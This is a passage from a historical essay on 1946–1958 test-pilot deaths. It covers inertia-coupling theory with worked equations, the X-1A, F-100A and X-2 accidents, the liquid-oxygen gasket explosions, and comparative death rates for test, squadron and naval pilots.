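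Most of the aircraft's weight lies along the fuselage, so it behaves much like a heavy rod. During a roll, the rod spins around the direction of flight. If the nose points slightly away from that direction, the nose and tail each travel in a circle and tend to fly outwards, which makes the angle larger. The horizontal tail resists this movement up and down, and the vertical fin resists it from side to side. If the roll is fast enough, one of them is too weak to hold the aircraft in line.

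To put this into equations, let θ be the nose's angle up or down, ψ its angle to the side, and p the roll rate. The pitch frequency ω₁ and the yaw frequency ω₂ measure how quickly the nose would swing back and forth in each direction if the aircraft were not rolling. A stronger spring gives a higher frequency. In the simplest case, with all the weight along the fuselage and no damping, Phillips's equations become

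θ″ − 2pψ′ + (ω₁² − p²)θ = 0

ψ″ + 2pθ′ + (ω₂² − p²)ψ = 0

The p² in each bracket is the outward pull, which subtracts from the spring's strength. The 2p terms connect the two directions, because rolling changes up-and-down motion into side-to-side motion as the pilot sees it.

To find out whether a small disturbance will grow, suppose that both angles change in proportion to e^(st), where t is time. This is possible only if

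s⁴ + (ω₁² + ω₂² + 2p²)s² + (ω₁² − p²)(ω₂² − p²) = 0

If the last term is negative, one solution for s is a positive number and the disturbance grows exponentially. If the last term is positive, the nose swings back and forth but the swings don't grow. The pilot therefore keeps control when

(ω₁² − p²)(ω₂² − p²) > 0

Suppose that an aircraft has a pitch frequency of 3 radians per second and a yaw frequency of 1.5, and that the pilot rolls it at 2 radians per second. This is about 115 degrees per second, so a complete roll takes just over three seconds. The condition gives

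(9 − 4) × (2.25 − 4) = 5 × (−1.75) = −8.75

The result is negative, so the aircraft diverges. Solving for s gives about 0.67, so the disturbance doubles roughly every second. It grows by about 70 percent in a quarter of a roll, which a pilot might hardly notice, but eightfold in a complete roll, which turns an error of 2 degrees into 16. Phillips similarly concluded that rolls of up to 90 degrees would probably not cause large changes in attitude, but that a 360-degree roll might.

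A larger fin makes the sideways spring stronger. If it raises the yaw frequency to 2.5, the condition becomes

(9 − 4) × (6.25 − 4) = 5 × 2.25 = 11.25

The pilot can now make the same roll safely. The aircraft would also have been stable with the small fin if he had rolled much faster, because at 4 radians per second both brackets are negative and their product is positive. Phillips compared this to a spinning shaft, which shakes badly at certain critical speeds and runs smoothly above them. This is useful for missiles that spin all the time, but a pilot would have to pass through the dangerous range of roll rates to reach the faster roll, and again when he stopped rolling.

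The danger comes from the difference between the two frequencies, because if they are equal, the two brackets are equal too and their product can't be negative. Phillips demonstrated this at a Langley seminar by joining wooden rods and spinning them between his hands. The rods stayed in line when he joined them with wire, which bends equally easily in every direction, but the free rod flew outwards when he used a flat strip of celluloid, which bends easily in only one direction.

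The calculation assumes a constant roll rate, small angles and a steady airspeed, and it leaves out damping and the weight in the wings. Damping helps most when the roll rate and both frequencies are close together. Elsewhere, Phillips found that realistic amounts slowed the divergence only slightly. Weight in the wings reduces the fin strength that the aircraft needs. USAF Test Pilot School's *Roll Coupling* (1989), a chapter from a training manual, objects to the name "inertial coupling" because air forces matter as well as inertia. The formula includes both, since the frequencies depend on the air forces and the p² terms come from inertia.

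The same formula explains why pilots of older aircraft had not met the problem. Jet fighters had shorter wings and carried more of their weight in the fuselage. They also flew much higher, where thin air weakens the aerodynamic forces that keep the nose aligned with the airflow but doesn't slow the roll very much. Phillips calculated the effect for an existing transonic research aircraft rolling at Mach 0.8. The roll rate overtook the pitch frequency at either 28,000 or 46,000 feet, depending on the aircraft's centre of gravity. An aircraft could therefore pass its rolling tests at low altitude and diverge in the same roll higher up.

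### Yeager's tumble in the X-1A

People sometimes cite Chuck Yeager's flight of 12 December 1953 as an example of inertia coupling. Yeager was flying the X-1A, a longer version of the X-1 that carried more fuel, and had reached Mach 2.44 at about 74,000 feet when the aircraft began to roll slowly to the left. He corrected, and it rolled quickly to the right. He corrected again, and it snapped left and tumbled out of control. It fell almost 50,000 feet in 51 seconds and slowed from about 1,600 miles per hour to 170. An NACA instrument on board recorded forces of up to 11 g, or 11 times normal gravity, and Yeager cracked the canopy with his helmet. The aircraft ended up in an upside-down spin, which Yeager turned into an ordinary one before recovering and gliding back to the lake bed.

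Hallion puts the tumble down to a loss of directional stability, which is the fin's ability to bring the nose back into line with the direction of flight. In supersonic air, the sideways force from a thin fin, for a given angle and a given pressure from the moving air, falls roughly in proportion to

1 / √(M² − 1)

At Mach 2.44 the fin is therefore only about half as effective as at Mach 1.5. The front of the fuselage tends to swing the aircraft sideways, and this tendency doesn't decline in the same way, so at some speed the fin can no longer overcome it. The air at 74,000 feet was also too thin for the controls to stop the motion.

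*Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (Day, 1997), written by an engineer who worked at the NACA's Edwards station in the 1950s, lists four aircraft that suffered violent inertia coupling, and the X-1A is not among them. Inertia coupling and a weak fin are compatible explanations, though. As the fin loses its effect, the yaw frequency falls towards zero, and then even a slow roll makes the product in Phillips's condition negative. Inertia coupling may well have made the tumble worse, but the weak fin was the underlying problem. When Frank Everest took the similar X-1B to Mach 2.3 a year later, its wings rocked by as much as 70 degrees until he carefully slowed down.

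Before Yeager's flight, engineers had used wind-tunnel results, data from earlier flights and an early computer to estimate how the X-1A would behave. They suspected that its directional stability would deteriorate quickly above Mach 2.3, but they did not know exactly what would happen to an aircraft that went past that speed.

### George Welch and the F-100

George Welch, the chief test pilot of North American Aviation, was killed on 12 October 1954 while testing the company's F-100A Super Sabre, a fighter the Air Force had already ordered in large numbers. He was showing that its structure could withstand a dive at about Mach 1.5, according to a biography of Welch published with The Tartan Terror's *Wg Cdr Inder Mohan Chopra (Chopie) 1932-2015* (2006). As he rolled the aircraft while pulling out, it swung more than 15 degrees sideways and broke up. Welch ejected but died of his injuries.

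Later simulations described by Day help explain why this manoeuvre was so dangerous. They showed almost no coupling if the F-100A's weight lay exactly along the direction of flight when the roll began. The more the fuselage tilted away from that direction, the further it swung. A pilot pulling out of a dive raises the nose above the direction of flight, so Welch would have started his roll with the fuselage already tilted.

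Fifteen days after Welch's death, the NACA pilot Joe Walker had much the same experience and survived. He was flying the Douglas X-3, which had a very long fuselage and tiny wings. When he rolled it abruptly at Mach 0.92, the nose rose 20 degrees and swung 16 degrees sideways. Walker regained control after five seconds, accelerated to Mach 1.05 and tried again. The forces on the aircraft went from almost 7 g in one direction to 7 g in the other. Its instruments recorded the nose beginning to swing away as the roll rate reached about 2.5 radians per second, the critical rate engineers calculated for the X-3. This flight is better evidence for Phillips's theory than Welch's crash because the aircraft returned intact with a full set of measurements.

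The NACA then tested its own F-100A. In one roll at Mach 0.7 and 32,000 feet, it swung 26 degrees sideways and the load on it exceeded the design limit by half. Day gives the critical roll rate under those conditions as 1.6 radians per second, or about 92 degrees per second, which is not especially fast for a fighter. The test was well below the speed of sound, so an aircraft could swing dangerously sideways without shock waves causing it.

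North American had already considered a larger fin. Under pressure from the Air Force and the NACA, it cut the delivery time from more than 90 days to nine. Scott Crossfield, an NACA pilot, tested the aircraft with the original fin and with fins 11.3 and 27.5 percent larger. The largest roughly doubled the aircraft's directional stability. A fin must first cancel out the fuselage's tendency to swing sideways, and only the remaining effect keeps the aircraft straight, so a modest increase in fin size could greatly increase stability.

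By Phillips's simple formula, doubling the stability would raise the critical roll rate by only about 40 percent, from 92 to 130 degrees per second, because frequency depends on the square root of the spring's strength. That was apparently enough, as Day reports little or no further trouble of this kind after North American fitted the largest fin, extended the wingtips and returned the F-100A to service. Two years later, inertia coupling contributed to Mel Apt's loss of control above Mach 3 in the X-2, according to NASA's *50th Anniversary of Two Historic X-2 Milestones Celebrated* (2006).

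Whether the problem that killed Welch was "unknown" depends on whose knowledge counts. Phillips had published the theory, the warning signs and the remedy in 1948. But the F-100A still reached test pilots with too small a fin, and nobody had yet shown in flight how badly a full-sized fighter could behave.

### Deaths from ordinary failures

Howard Lilly took the Skystreak to Mach 0.88 in a programme on stability at transonic speeds, four days before an engine failure killed him. On 3 May 1948 he took off at noon but soon landed because the landing gear would not lock. He tried again late that afternoon. Just after take-off, part of the engine's compressor broke, and the pieces cut the fuel lines and the controls. The aircraft caught fire, rolled and dived into the lake bed. It had no ejection seat. The pilot could detach the nose section and then bail out, but this worked only at high altitude.

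Engineers knew well that compressors could break, which weakens the argument that Lilly's accident was a consequence of experimental flying. The argument still has some basis, because jet engines were new and his was an early model that fell short of the standard of later ones.

Iven Kincheloe, an X-2 pilot whom the Air Force had chosen as its lead pilot for the X-15, died on 26 July 1958. The engine of his F-104 failed on take-off and he did not survive the ejection, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2017).

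Other deaths are harder to classify. Hallion mentions Ryland Carter, an NACA pilot whose P-51H Mustang broke up in a dive two weeks after Lilly's crash, and Herb Hoover, who had flown the X-1 and died when a B-45 jet bomber broke up near Langley. Either aircraft could have run into compressibility in a dive, but a weak part or a violent manoeuvre can also break up an aircraft. Ray Popson, an Air Force pilot, died in the Bell X-5, whose wings could change their angle in flight. The moving wings worked, but the tail and fin were poorly positioned, and the aircraft was liable to go into a violent spin when it stalled.

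Eleven named pilots who died between 1946 and 1958 can be sorted as follows:

| Pilot | Year | Aircraft | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey de Havilland | 1946 | DH 108 | Transonic oscillation |
| Howard Lilly | 1948 | D-558-1 | Engine failure |
| Ryland Carter | 1948 | P-51H | Break-up in a dive, cause uncertain |
| Glen Edwards | 1948 | YB-49 | Uncertain |
| Stuart Muller-Rowland | 1950 | DH 108 | Probably transonic oscillation |
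| George Genders | 1950 | DH 108 | Spin at low speed |
| Herb Hoover | 1952 | B-45 | Break-up in flight, cause uncertain |
| Ray Popson | 1953 | X-5 | Stall and spin |
| George Welch | 1954 | F-100A | Weak fin and inertia coupling |
| Mel Apt | 1956 | X-2 | Inertia coupling |
| Iven Kincheloe | 1958 | F-104 | Engine failure |

The way aircraft behaved near or beyond the speed of sound probably caused four of the 11 deaths, or six if compressibility also killed Carter and Hoover. Genders and Popson died at low speed because of the aerodynamics of unusual designs. Including them, between six and nine deaths had an aerodynamic cause, depending on what happened in the three uncertain cases. Two were plainly engine failures. Counting explosions of liquid oxygen and fuel systems in rocket aircraft, such as the X-2 explosion of 1953, would add deaths that had nothing to do with control.

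These 11 are a biased sample, because histories are more likely to include a mysterious dive near Mach 1 than an engine failure over the runway. High-speed aerodynamics therefore probably caused a smaller share of deaths than the table suggests.

None of the four pilots on NASA's list of those who died flying from its Edwards centre was killed by the compressibility effects that the centre's first pilots had gone to Muroc to study. The list is a useful check because it doesn't depend on whether a crash became famous. It includes Lilly, Joe Walker, Richard Gray, who crashed in 1982 on a flight to keep up his skills, and Michael Adams, who crashed in an X-15. Investigators concluded that malfunctioning systems had distracted Adams and that he may also have had vertigo.

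Four deaths are too few to give a reliable percentage, and a centre with unusually careful engineers may have avoided accidents that killed pilots elsewhere. Together with the table, though, they suggest that high-speed aerodynamics caused perhaps a quarter to a half of deaths among experimental and research pilots in this period. The share was presumably much smaller among production test pilots, who mostly flew aircraft that others had already tested at those speeds.

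## What the deaths taught and which could have been avoided

The third premise is that test pilots' deaths produced knowledge that engineers used and could not have got in a safer way. Engineers sometimes needed a pilot to find a fault that could not be found on the ground, but they hardly ever needed him to die. A pilot who lost control and recovered brought back the same information, usually with his instruments intact, and could describe what had happened. The best explanation of Geoffrey de Havilland's crash came from Eric Brown, who experienced the same pitching and survived.

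A fairer test is whether engineers could have found the danger more safely with the methods they had at the time, such as a wind tunnel, an unmanned model, a simulator or a more cautious flight. The answer depends on what people already knew and what the accident added. By this test, the two men who died in the X-2 explosion of 1953 almost certainly died needlessly, and so did Mel Apt in 1956. The case for calling the deaths needless is weaker for some earlier crashes.

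### Small steps towards Mach 1

The X-1 programme is the best-known example of the careful approach. By the end of May 1947, Bell's pilots had made 20 powered flights in two of the aircraft without an accident, according to Hallion. Yeager then took 46 days to get from Mach 0.85 to Mach 1.06, in steps that the engineers checked between flights. Tests of small models on the wing of a diving fighter had provided useful data only up to about Mach 0.93. Walter Williams, who led the NACA team, remembered "a very lonely feeling" as the data ran out.

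Small steps work when a fault grows gradually and the pilot can undo the last step, as Yeager did when his elevator stopped working near Mach 1. A model might have shown that the elevator would weaken, but someone still had to find out whether a pilot could fly through Mach 1 by tilting the whole tail instead.

Two flights in late 1953 allow a rough comparison of patient and hurried testing. NACA pilots had spent two years exploring the Douglas Skyrocket's behavior above Mach 1, and had learned that it could roll dangerously when the pilot pushed over from a climb into level flight. On 20 November, Scott Crossfield took it to Mach 2.005 without trouble. Three weeks later, Yeager's much newer X-1A tumbled at Mach 2.44. The comparison isn't clean, because Yeager was flying a good deal faster and Crossfield was also after a record. But Yeager survived, and in July 1955 the NACA sent the aircraft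 industry a report on what had gone wrong, so the industry was warned about weak fins above Mach 2 without a death.

### The exploding gaskets

Between 1951 and 1955, four American rocket aircraft exploded before leaving their carrier aircraft. They carried liquid oxygen to burn their fuel, and some oily substances explode if struck while in contact with liquid oxygen.

| Aircraft | Date | What was happening | People hurt | First explanation |
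|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-1D | 22 August 1951 | The pilot was dumping propellant in the air | None | Fuel vapour and a spark |
| Third X-1 | 9 November 1951 | The pilot was pressurising the oxygen tank on the ground | Joe Cannon, badly burned | A burst nitrogen system |
| Second X-2 | 12 May 1953 | The crew was testing the oxygen supply in the air | Jean Ziegler and Frank Wolko, killed | None |
| X-1A | 8 August 1955 | The crew was about a minute from launch | None | Leather gaskets |

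According to This Day in Aviation's *12 May 1953*, Ziegler, Bell's chief test pilot, was in the bomber's bomb bay above the X-2. He was testing a system that topped up the rocket aircraft's liquid oxygen tank as the oxygen boiled away. Wolko was an engineer aboard the bomber. The X-2 fell into Lake Ontario. According to NASA, searchers recovered almost no debris and investigators could not determine a cause.

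Investigators had much more evidence from the X-1A. Joe Walker was in the cockpit when the oxygen tank burst, and he climbed back into the bomber. The blast had pushed out the X-1A's landing gear, which made it risky for the bomber to land with the X-1A attached, so the crew dropped it on a bombing range. Investigators collected the wreckage and compared it with the X-1B, a sister aircraft. They found an oily sludge in the X-1B's oxygen tank. A Bell representative told them the company found it all the time and just wiped it out.

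Donald Bellman, an NACA engineer, sent samples to two laboratories. The commercial laboratory reported little more than that such a substance should not be near liquid oxygen. The Air Force's chemists identified it as tricresyl phosphate, which manufacturers used to treat leather. All the destroyed aircraft had joints with gaskets of Ulmer leather soaked in equal parts of this chemical and wax. When a joint squeezed the leather overnight, the chemical seeped out and could run into the tank. Bellman's team dropped a two-kilogram steel bar three metres onto samples of the leather soaked in liquid oxygen and onto frozen drops of the chemical. They did this 30 times and got an explosion every time. If the true chance of an explosion had been 90 percent, 30 explosions in a row would have happened only about 4 percent of the time.

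The tests showed that the gaskets could explode, but not that they had exploded in every aircraft. The evidence is strong for the X-1A, because the investigators also ruled out an electrical spark, metal fatigue and excess pressure in the tank. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *August 22, 1951* also attributes the X-1D explosion to a gasket, and Hallion agrees. The case that a gasket caused the second X-2's explosion is based on its similarity to the others.

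The cause of the third X-1's explosion is less certain. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 153804* states that the gaskets caused it, but Hallion thinks the original explanation may have been right. Tests confirmed that the aircraft's nitrogen tubing tended to break when jolted, and pieces of tubing lay as far as 75 metres from the explosion. The best argument for a common cause is that no early rocket research aircraft had another such explosion after the investigation.

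Companies that sold bottled gas had known from laboratory tests since 1950 or 1951 that leather gaskets were dangerous. Bell and the Air Force could have learned this at least a year before Ziegler and Wolko died, by asking the right people or by dropping a weight on a scrap of leather. The explosion that killed the two men didn't reveal the cause, which investigators found more than two years later from an accident in which nobody was hurt. The X-1D board's theory that a spark was to blame probably made things worse, because it gave engineers no reason to look at the gaskets.

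### The X-2's warning from the simulator

Bell built the X-2 to study heating and control at speeds up to Mach 3. The company had hoped to finish the first one in 1948, but problems with the steel and nickel-alloy structure and the engine caused years of delay. In the meantime, the Skyrocket supplied much of the information on swept wings that engineers had wanted from the X-2. In October 1955 the Air Force threatened to cancel the programme unless the surviving aircraft flew under power by the end of the year. Frank Everest made the powered flight in November, with a brief fire in the engine bay, and the Air Force called the test a success.

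By then the NACA's project engineer, Richard Day, had programmed a computer to simulate the aircraft, with a control stick and a screen for the pilot. Before the powered flights began, his team set the simulator to Mach 3 and tried to bank. The wings stayed level or rolled the wrong way, and then the simulated aircraft went violently out of control.

The fault lay in the X-2's ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings that roll an aircraft. They also pushed the nose sideways, and the pilot could not correct this with the rudder because it stayed locked at supersonic speed. Only the fin resisted the push. If the fin was weak, the aircraft slid sideways, and the slide rolled it the opposite way from the one the pilot wanted.

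Suppose that moving the ailerons produces a rolling force R and a sideways force Y on the nose. The fin pushes back with force F for each degree of slide, so the slide settles at Y/F degrees. If each degree of slide rolls the aircraft the wrong way with force W, the net roll is

R − W × (Y / F)

With illustrative values of R = 10, Y = 4, W = 3 and F = 2, the aircraft slides by 2 degrees and the net roll is 4, in the intended direction. If the fin is half as strong, the slide grows to 4 degrees and the net roll is −2, so the aircraft rolls left when the pilot moves the stick right. On the X-2, both higher speed and a higher nose weakened the fin's effect.

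However, the simulator relied on extrapolation above Mach 2.4. Engineers calculated the aircraft's stability from small control movements that pilots made in flight, and no pilot had made them above that speed (Day and Reisert, 1959, *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane*). On the most pessimistic assumptions, the X-2 remained stable between Mach 2.7 and 3.2 with its nose about 2 degrees above the airflow, but went out of control above 4 degrees. A turn needs more lift and therefore a higher nose, so the engineers told the pilots not to turn until they had slowed to Mach 2.4.

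Everest followed this advice. He reached Mach 2.87 in July 1956 and slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning for home. His flight showed that the X-2 could go that fast in nearly straight flight, but it gave little evidence about turning at that speed. The programme was also raising its speeds in large steps, from Mach 1.40 in April to Mach 2.53 in May. NACA engineers had urged the Air Force not to jump half a Mach number at a time.

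### Mel Apt's flight

In June 1956 the Air Force agreed to hand the X-2 to the NACA between 15 September and 1 October. That summer Everest left for another post, and Iven Kincheloe flew the X-2 to 126,200 feet on 7 September. According to Merlin's *Starbuster*, Kincheloe then tried to reach Mach 3.05, but engine faults ended each attempt. The Air Force asked for more time so that Apt could qualify in the aircraft.

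Merlin and NASA say this extension was for two months, while Hallion says one. NASA says the service wanted the extra time to exceed Mach 3, but Merlin says the request did not explicitly mention this. Apt flew on 27 September, within the period agreed in June, so the length of the extension probably mattered less than the decision to try a very fast flight with a new pilot just before the handover.

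Apt was well prepared in some ways. He had flown so many tests of inertia coupling in the F-100 that Hallion calls him perhaps the most experienced pilot at Edwards on the subject. Merlin writes that Apt's preparation also included several hours in the simulator, briefings from NACA specialists, practice landings without power in an F-86 and ground runs of the X-2's engine. But Apt had never flown a rocket aircraft or even glided in the X-2. Officials at Edwards had long ago decided that a practice glide had no value because it was the easiest part of the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Flight of the X-2* (1957). An Air Force officer told the magazine that Apt was "probably overtrained".

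Apt's instructions were contradictory. Merlin writes that officials first limited him to Mach 2.45, close to the speed at which he could safely turn, and later changed the limit. The final plan called for the flight path that would give the aircraft the most energy, and a pilot who flew it well was certain to pass Mach 3. But a senior official later said that Apt had orders to stay within previous limits and make no special effort to go fast. Boslaugh, in *At the High Speed Flight Station*, gives the planned speed as Mach 2.8, still much too fast for a turn.

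Apt's superiors put his chance of flying a perfect path at one in a thousand and relied on him to fly imperfectly, but he flew the path almost exactly. The engine also ran 12.5 seconds longer than on Everest's fastest flight. Apt reached Mach 3.196 and began a left turn within seconds of the engine stopping. His commander, Brigadier General J. S. Holtoner, later regretted not giving him a speed limit.

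As the turn tightened, the nose rose to 5 degrees above the airflow. Apt moved the ailerons to stop the aircraft rolling left, but it kept rolling for seven seconds, as the simulator had predicted. When the roll reached about 77 degrees per second, inertia coupling set in, and within about a second the X-2 was in a supersonic spin.

Apt tried twice to recover. At about 40,000 feet he separated the nose of the aircraft, which served as an escape capsule. Its parachute only steadied it and slowed it to about 120 miles per hour, so he still had to throw off the canopy, undo his straps and jump. He hit the ground before he could get out. According to NASA's *Bell X-2 Starbuster*, NACA representatives had worried that the escape system might be dangerous.

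Nobody knows why Apt turned so early. Hallion suggests slow instruments may have misled him, since the cockpit camera showed the Mach meter reading 3 for more than ten seconds. But Mach 3 was already far above the Mach 2.4 in his briefing, so a slow instrument can't be the whole explanation. Day suggests Apt feared he could not glide back to the lake bed, or distrusted the simulator, as most pilots did. He had no engine power and was further from the lake than anyone had expected, so he had to either fly further away or turn too fast. Boslaugh says Day radioed "Don't turn yet!" but was too late.

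### What the NACA got from the wreck

The X-2 came down in the desert in three large pieces, with its recording instruments almost undamaged. Daylight had fogged parts of their film, which the FBI tried but failed to restore, but the engineers could read most of the fatal sequence. Day writes that the traces looked exactly like those from the simulator, particularly from the training runs before the flight. The NACA set up the wreck in a hangar for the investigators and filmed a model of the X-2 repeating its last movements, one frame for every tenth of a second.

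Supporters of the programme said Apt's death had been worthwhile. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1957 that the recordings would make future pilots safer, and NASA's anniversary account says the accident "provided valuable lessons". Hallion thinks the X-2's research "was nil". He notes that its few heating results came from temperature-sensitive paint, and that unmanned rocket models could have supplied them more easily.

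Hallion is a little too harsh. Day and Reisert found that the X-2 had been slightly more stable than its wind-tunnel model, and engineers could use that correction. The tunnel results implied trouble above Mach 3.1 even with the nose low, but Apt had no trouble until he turned. The accident also showed engineers that they could trust a simulator beyond the speeds at which they had flight data. They developed a better guidance system for the X-15 partly because the X-2's instruments had been slow.

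They could have learned nearly all of this without the crash. The NACA obtained fuller wind tunnel results, at speeds from Mach 2.29 to 3.71, only after Apt died. A pilot could also have made small control movements at Mach 2.6 and then 2.8, keeping the nose low and slowing down before he turned. An Air Force historian asked why the service had put an inexperienced pilot on such a fast flight at the last minute, and concluded that it had taken "a calculated risk" with his life to set a record.

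The lesson about the ailerons was also forgotten. Eighteen years after the NACA found the problem on its simulator, Day writes, Rockwell engineers rediscovered it in wind-tunnel data for the Space Shuttle. They solved it with small rocket jets and a computerised control system.

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts Apt as the thirteenth test pilot to die at Edwards since 1950, or about two a year. This is further evidence against the story that 62 died there in 36 weeks of 1952.

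### What models and simulators could replace

After Britain cancelled the Miles M.52, a piloted supersonic aircraft, it turned to unmanned models instead. The NACA used models alongside piloted flights. In 1946 it began launching rocket-powered models of the X-2 from Wallops Island in Virginia to measure stability and control. A model could reach dangerous speeds without risking anyone's life, and if it broke up, engineers could build another. But models could not reveal some faults, which appeared only when a pilot tried to correct what the aircraft was doing.

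The X-15 had a fault of this kind. Because of the large fin beneath its fuselage, a sideways slide at supersonic speed with the nose high rolled the aircraft in the wrong direction. A pilot who corrected the roll in the normal way made the swings larger. NACA engineers reproduced the effect with an F-100C whose handling they could alter in flight. The swings died away when the pilot let go of the stick and grew when he took hold of it again, so an unmanned model would have seemed stable.

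Day found this fault on a simulator while planning the X-15's highest flights. He traced it to the lower fin, and when he removed the fin's movable section in the simulation, pilots could control the aircraft even without its automatic damping. Engineers needed a person to reveal the danger, but that person could do it in a simulator on the ground.

Simulators could not have fully replaced test pilots, because they were only as accurate as the measurements engineers put into them. In 1946 there was no such simulator for the DH 108, and data from models near Mach 1 were contradictory. It is therefore harder to judge whether the earlier deaths could have been avoided than whether Apt's could.

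| Pilot | What engineers already knew | What the crash added | A safer way to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey de Havilland, 1946 | Shock waves could upset the controls | The DH 108 pitched violently at about Mach 0.88 | Approach that speed at greater height |
| Howard Lilly, 1948 | Engine compressors could break | Nothing about high-speed flight | Run the engine on a test stand |
| Stuart Muller-Rowland, 1950 | The DH 108 pitched violently at that speed | Probably very little | Stop diving it that fast |
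| George Genders, 1950 | Swept wings could stall at the tips | The DH 108 could tumble into an inverted spin | Test a model in a spin tunnel |
| George Welch, 1954 | Fast rolls could make an aircraft diverge | The F-100A needed a larger fin urgently | Make gentler rolls with full instruments |

Welch's death prompted action more than it taught anything new, because the theory of inertia coupling and the idea of a larger fin both already existed. If Welch had lived, the company might have taken much longer to change the fin, and squadron pilots might have died instead.

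De Havilland's crash is the strongest case for the premise. He seems to have met something nobody had seen in that aircraft, at a time when only a flight could settle the question. But he was diving at low altitude, where the pitching put the most load on the wings. Hallion says the crash strengthened the NACA researchers' belief that such tests should be done at high altitude, so they already believed this before he died.

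## Who else died: squadron pilots, spectators and airline passengers

After George Welch's death, the F-100A got a larger fin sooner than it otherwise would have, and the squadron pilots who flew it afterwards were safer. Testing is supposed to work this way. But in the early 1950s a squadron pilot who flew jet fighters ran about the same risk as a test pilot, and far more squadron pilots died. The fourth premise, that test pilots suffered most of the harm and squadron pilots did not go on dying of the same faults, is mostly wrong. The seventh premise, that the public was spared, is closer to the truth, but a prototype killed 29 spectators at an air show in 1952, and 56 people died in two crashes of the first jet airliner in 1954.

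### Death rates in the squadrons

The best figures on squadron pilots come from life insurers, who had to decide how much extra to charge pilots. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1953) gives a rate of 35.6 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years for US Air Force jet fighter pilots in 1951 and 1952. This excludes deaths from enemy action in the Korean War.

| Pilots | Deaths per 1,000 pilot-years |
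|---|---|
| US airlines | about 2 |
| Air Force transports | 6.7 |
| Air Force propeller bombers | 9.4 |
| Air Force helicopters | 14.6 |
| Air Force propeller fighters | 22.5 |
| Air Force jet fighters | 35.6 |

Fighters were dangerous even without jet engines. A propeller fighter pilot was more than three times as likely to die in a given year as a transport pilot. Changing from propeller fighters to jets raised the death rate by about another 60 percent.

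The figure for jets, 35.6 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, is consistent with the hourly death rate in the same report. Jet fighter pilots died at a rate of 12 to 15 per 100,000 flying hours, which would produce the yearly figure if they flew 245 to 290 hours a year. American naval pilots averaged 254 hours in 1952, which is within that range. Per hour, flying a jet fighter was about 60 times as dangerous as captaining an airliner. The yearly gap is smaller because an airline pilot could fly up to 1,000 hours a year.

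Some of the rates in the 1953 report cover only six months, so a few bad weeks could have distorted them. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1956) covers a longer period and puts the rate for Air Force fighter pilots at 27.4 from 1951 to 1954. That figure includes propeller fighters as well as jets, but the rate was still 26 in 1954, when most fighter units had changed to jets. The true rate for jet fighter pilots was therefore probably between 26 and 36.

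The most likely range for test pilots, 20 to 50, overlaps with this almost completely. If the careers in testing of Ken Ellis's 377 British test pilots averaged ten years, their rate was 27, the same as that of American fighter pilots. The first premise therefore needs a qualification. Test pilots died at a much higher rate than civilians, but probably not at a higher rate than pilots in the fighter squadrons that many of them came from.

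The comparison may understate the risk to experimental test pilots, because Ellis's average includes factory pilots. The men who dived prototypes in about 1950 could easily have had twice that rate. But even 50 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years is less than twice the rate for fighter pilots, a much smaller gap than people tend to imagine.

### A naval pilot's career

These yearly risks added up over a naval pilot's career. In 1952, again excluding deaths from enemy action, naval pilots' death rates fell steeply with age. The last column gives the chance of surviving each stage of a career from a pilot's 22nd birthday to his 42nd.

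| Age | Deaths per 1,000 pilot-years | Years at this age | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 25.6 | 3 | 92.5% |
| 25 to 29 | 13.4 | 5 | 93.5% |
| 30 to 34 | 9.1 | 5 | 95.5% |
| 35 and over | 5.2 | 7 | 96.4% |

A rate of 25.6 per 1,000 means that a pilot has a 0.9744 chance of surviving one year, and 0.9744³, or 0.925, of surviving three. To reach 42 he has to survive every stage, so the chances multiply:

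0.925 × 0.935 × 0.955 × 0.964 = 0.80

About one in five would die in an accident if the 1952 rates lasted for 20 years. The average rates for 1947 to 1952 were lower and give about 15 percent. The rates in the later Society of Actuaries report, which run to 1955, give 18 to 21 percent.

This is close to the 23 percent that Wolfe made famous. In a foreword dated 1983, Wolfe traces the figure to a military doctor's article in a medical journal and says that as late as 1970, a career Navy pilot had that chance of dying in an accident, not counting combat. The figure is quite believable, since at the 1952 rates, a pilot who started at 21 instead of 22 would have had a 22 percent chance of dying by 42.

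But most career Navy pilots never tested an aircraft. The 23 percent is therefore some of the best evidence that other pilots were in similar danger to test pilots, and it is a mistake to quote it as a test pilot's risk. Ellis's figure for British test pilots is not much higher, at 27 percent.

Young pilots died so often largely because of the aircraft they flew. In the second half of 1950, American military pilots aged 21 had 120 accidents per 100,000 hours, while those aged 35 to 39 had 22. When Air Force analysts adjusted for the danger of each type of aircraft, the rates became 76 and 29, and hardly varied between ages 22 and 34. The Society of Actuaries concluded that the type of aircraft mattered much more than age. Older pilots had often moved to transports or desk jobs and flew just enough to stay qualified, so the most dangerous aircraft went to men in their early twenties, who had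 the least experience.

### The RAF's losses and the Meteor

In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 37* (2006), Wing Commander Colin Cummings lists how many aircraft the RAF wrote off after accidents each year and how many people died.

| Year | Deaths | Aircraft written off |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 176 | 420 |
| 1948 | 205 | 424 |
| 1949 | 224 | 438 |
| 1950 | 238 | 380 |
| 1951 | 280 | 490 |
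| 1952 | 318 | 507 |
| 1953 | 333 | 483 |
| 1954 | 283 | 452 |
| 1955 | 182 | 305 |
| 1956 | 150 | 270 |
| 1957 | 139 | 233 |
| 1958 | 87 | 128 |

The number of aircraft is a little misleading, because the RAF sometimes scrapped damaged aircraft that it could have repaired if it had plenty of others. The deaths include passengers, so a single transport crash could add dozens. Even so, the RAF lost 605 people in accidents from 1947 to 1949, while the Ministry of Supply lost 15 staff in tests. Adding the manufacturers' test crews would narrow the gap only slightly.

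In 1952 the RAF lost 232 fighters and 141 fighter pilots. Ninety-four of the pilots died in Meteors, 40 in Vampires and seven in Hornets, which were propeller-driven. According to Cummings, this meant a pilot had a one-in-sixteen chance of dying within 18 months. That works out at about 42 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, which is higher than the American rate for jet fighters and near the top of the likely range for test pilots.

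The Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter, entered service in 1944. Writers commonly put its losses over its whole RAF career at about 890 aircraft and 450 pilots. If that is right, about a fifth of those pilots died in 1952 alone, when the aircraft had been flying with squadrons for eight years. The 1952 figure is better documented than the career total.

### What killed the squadron pilots

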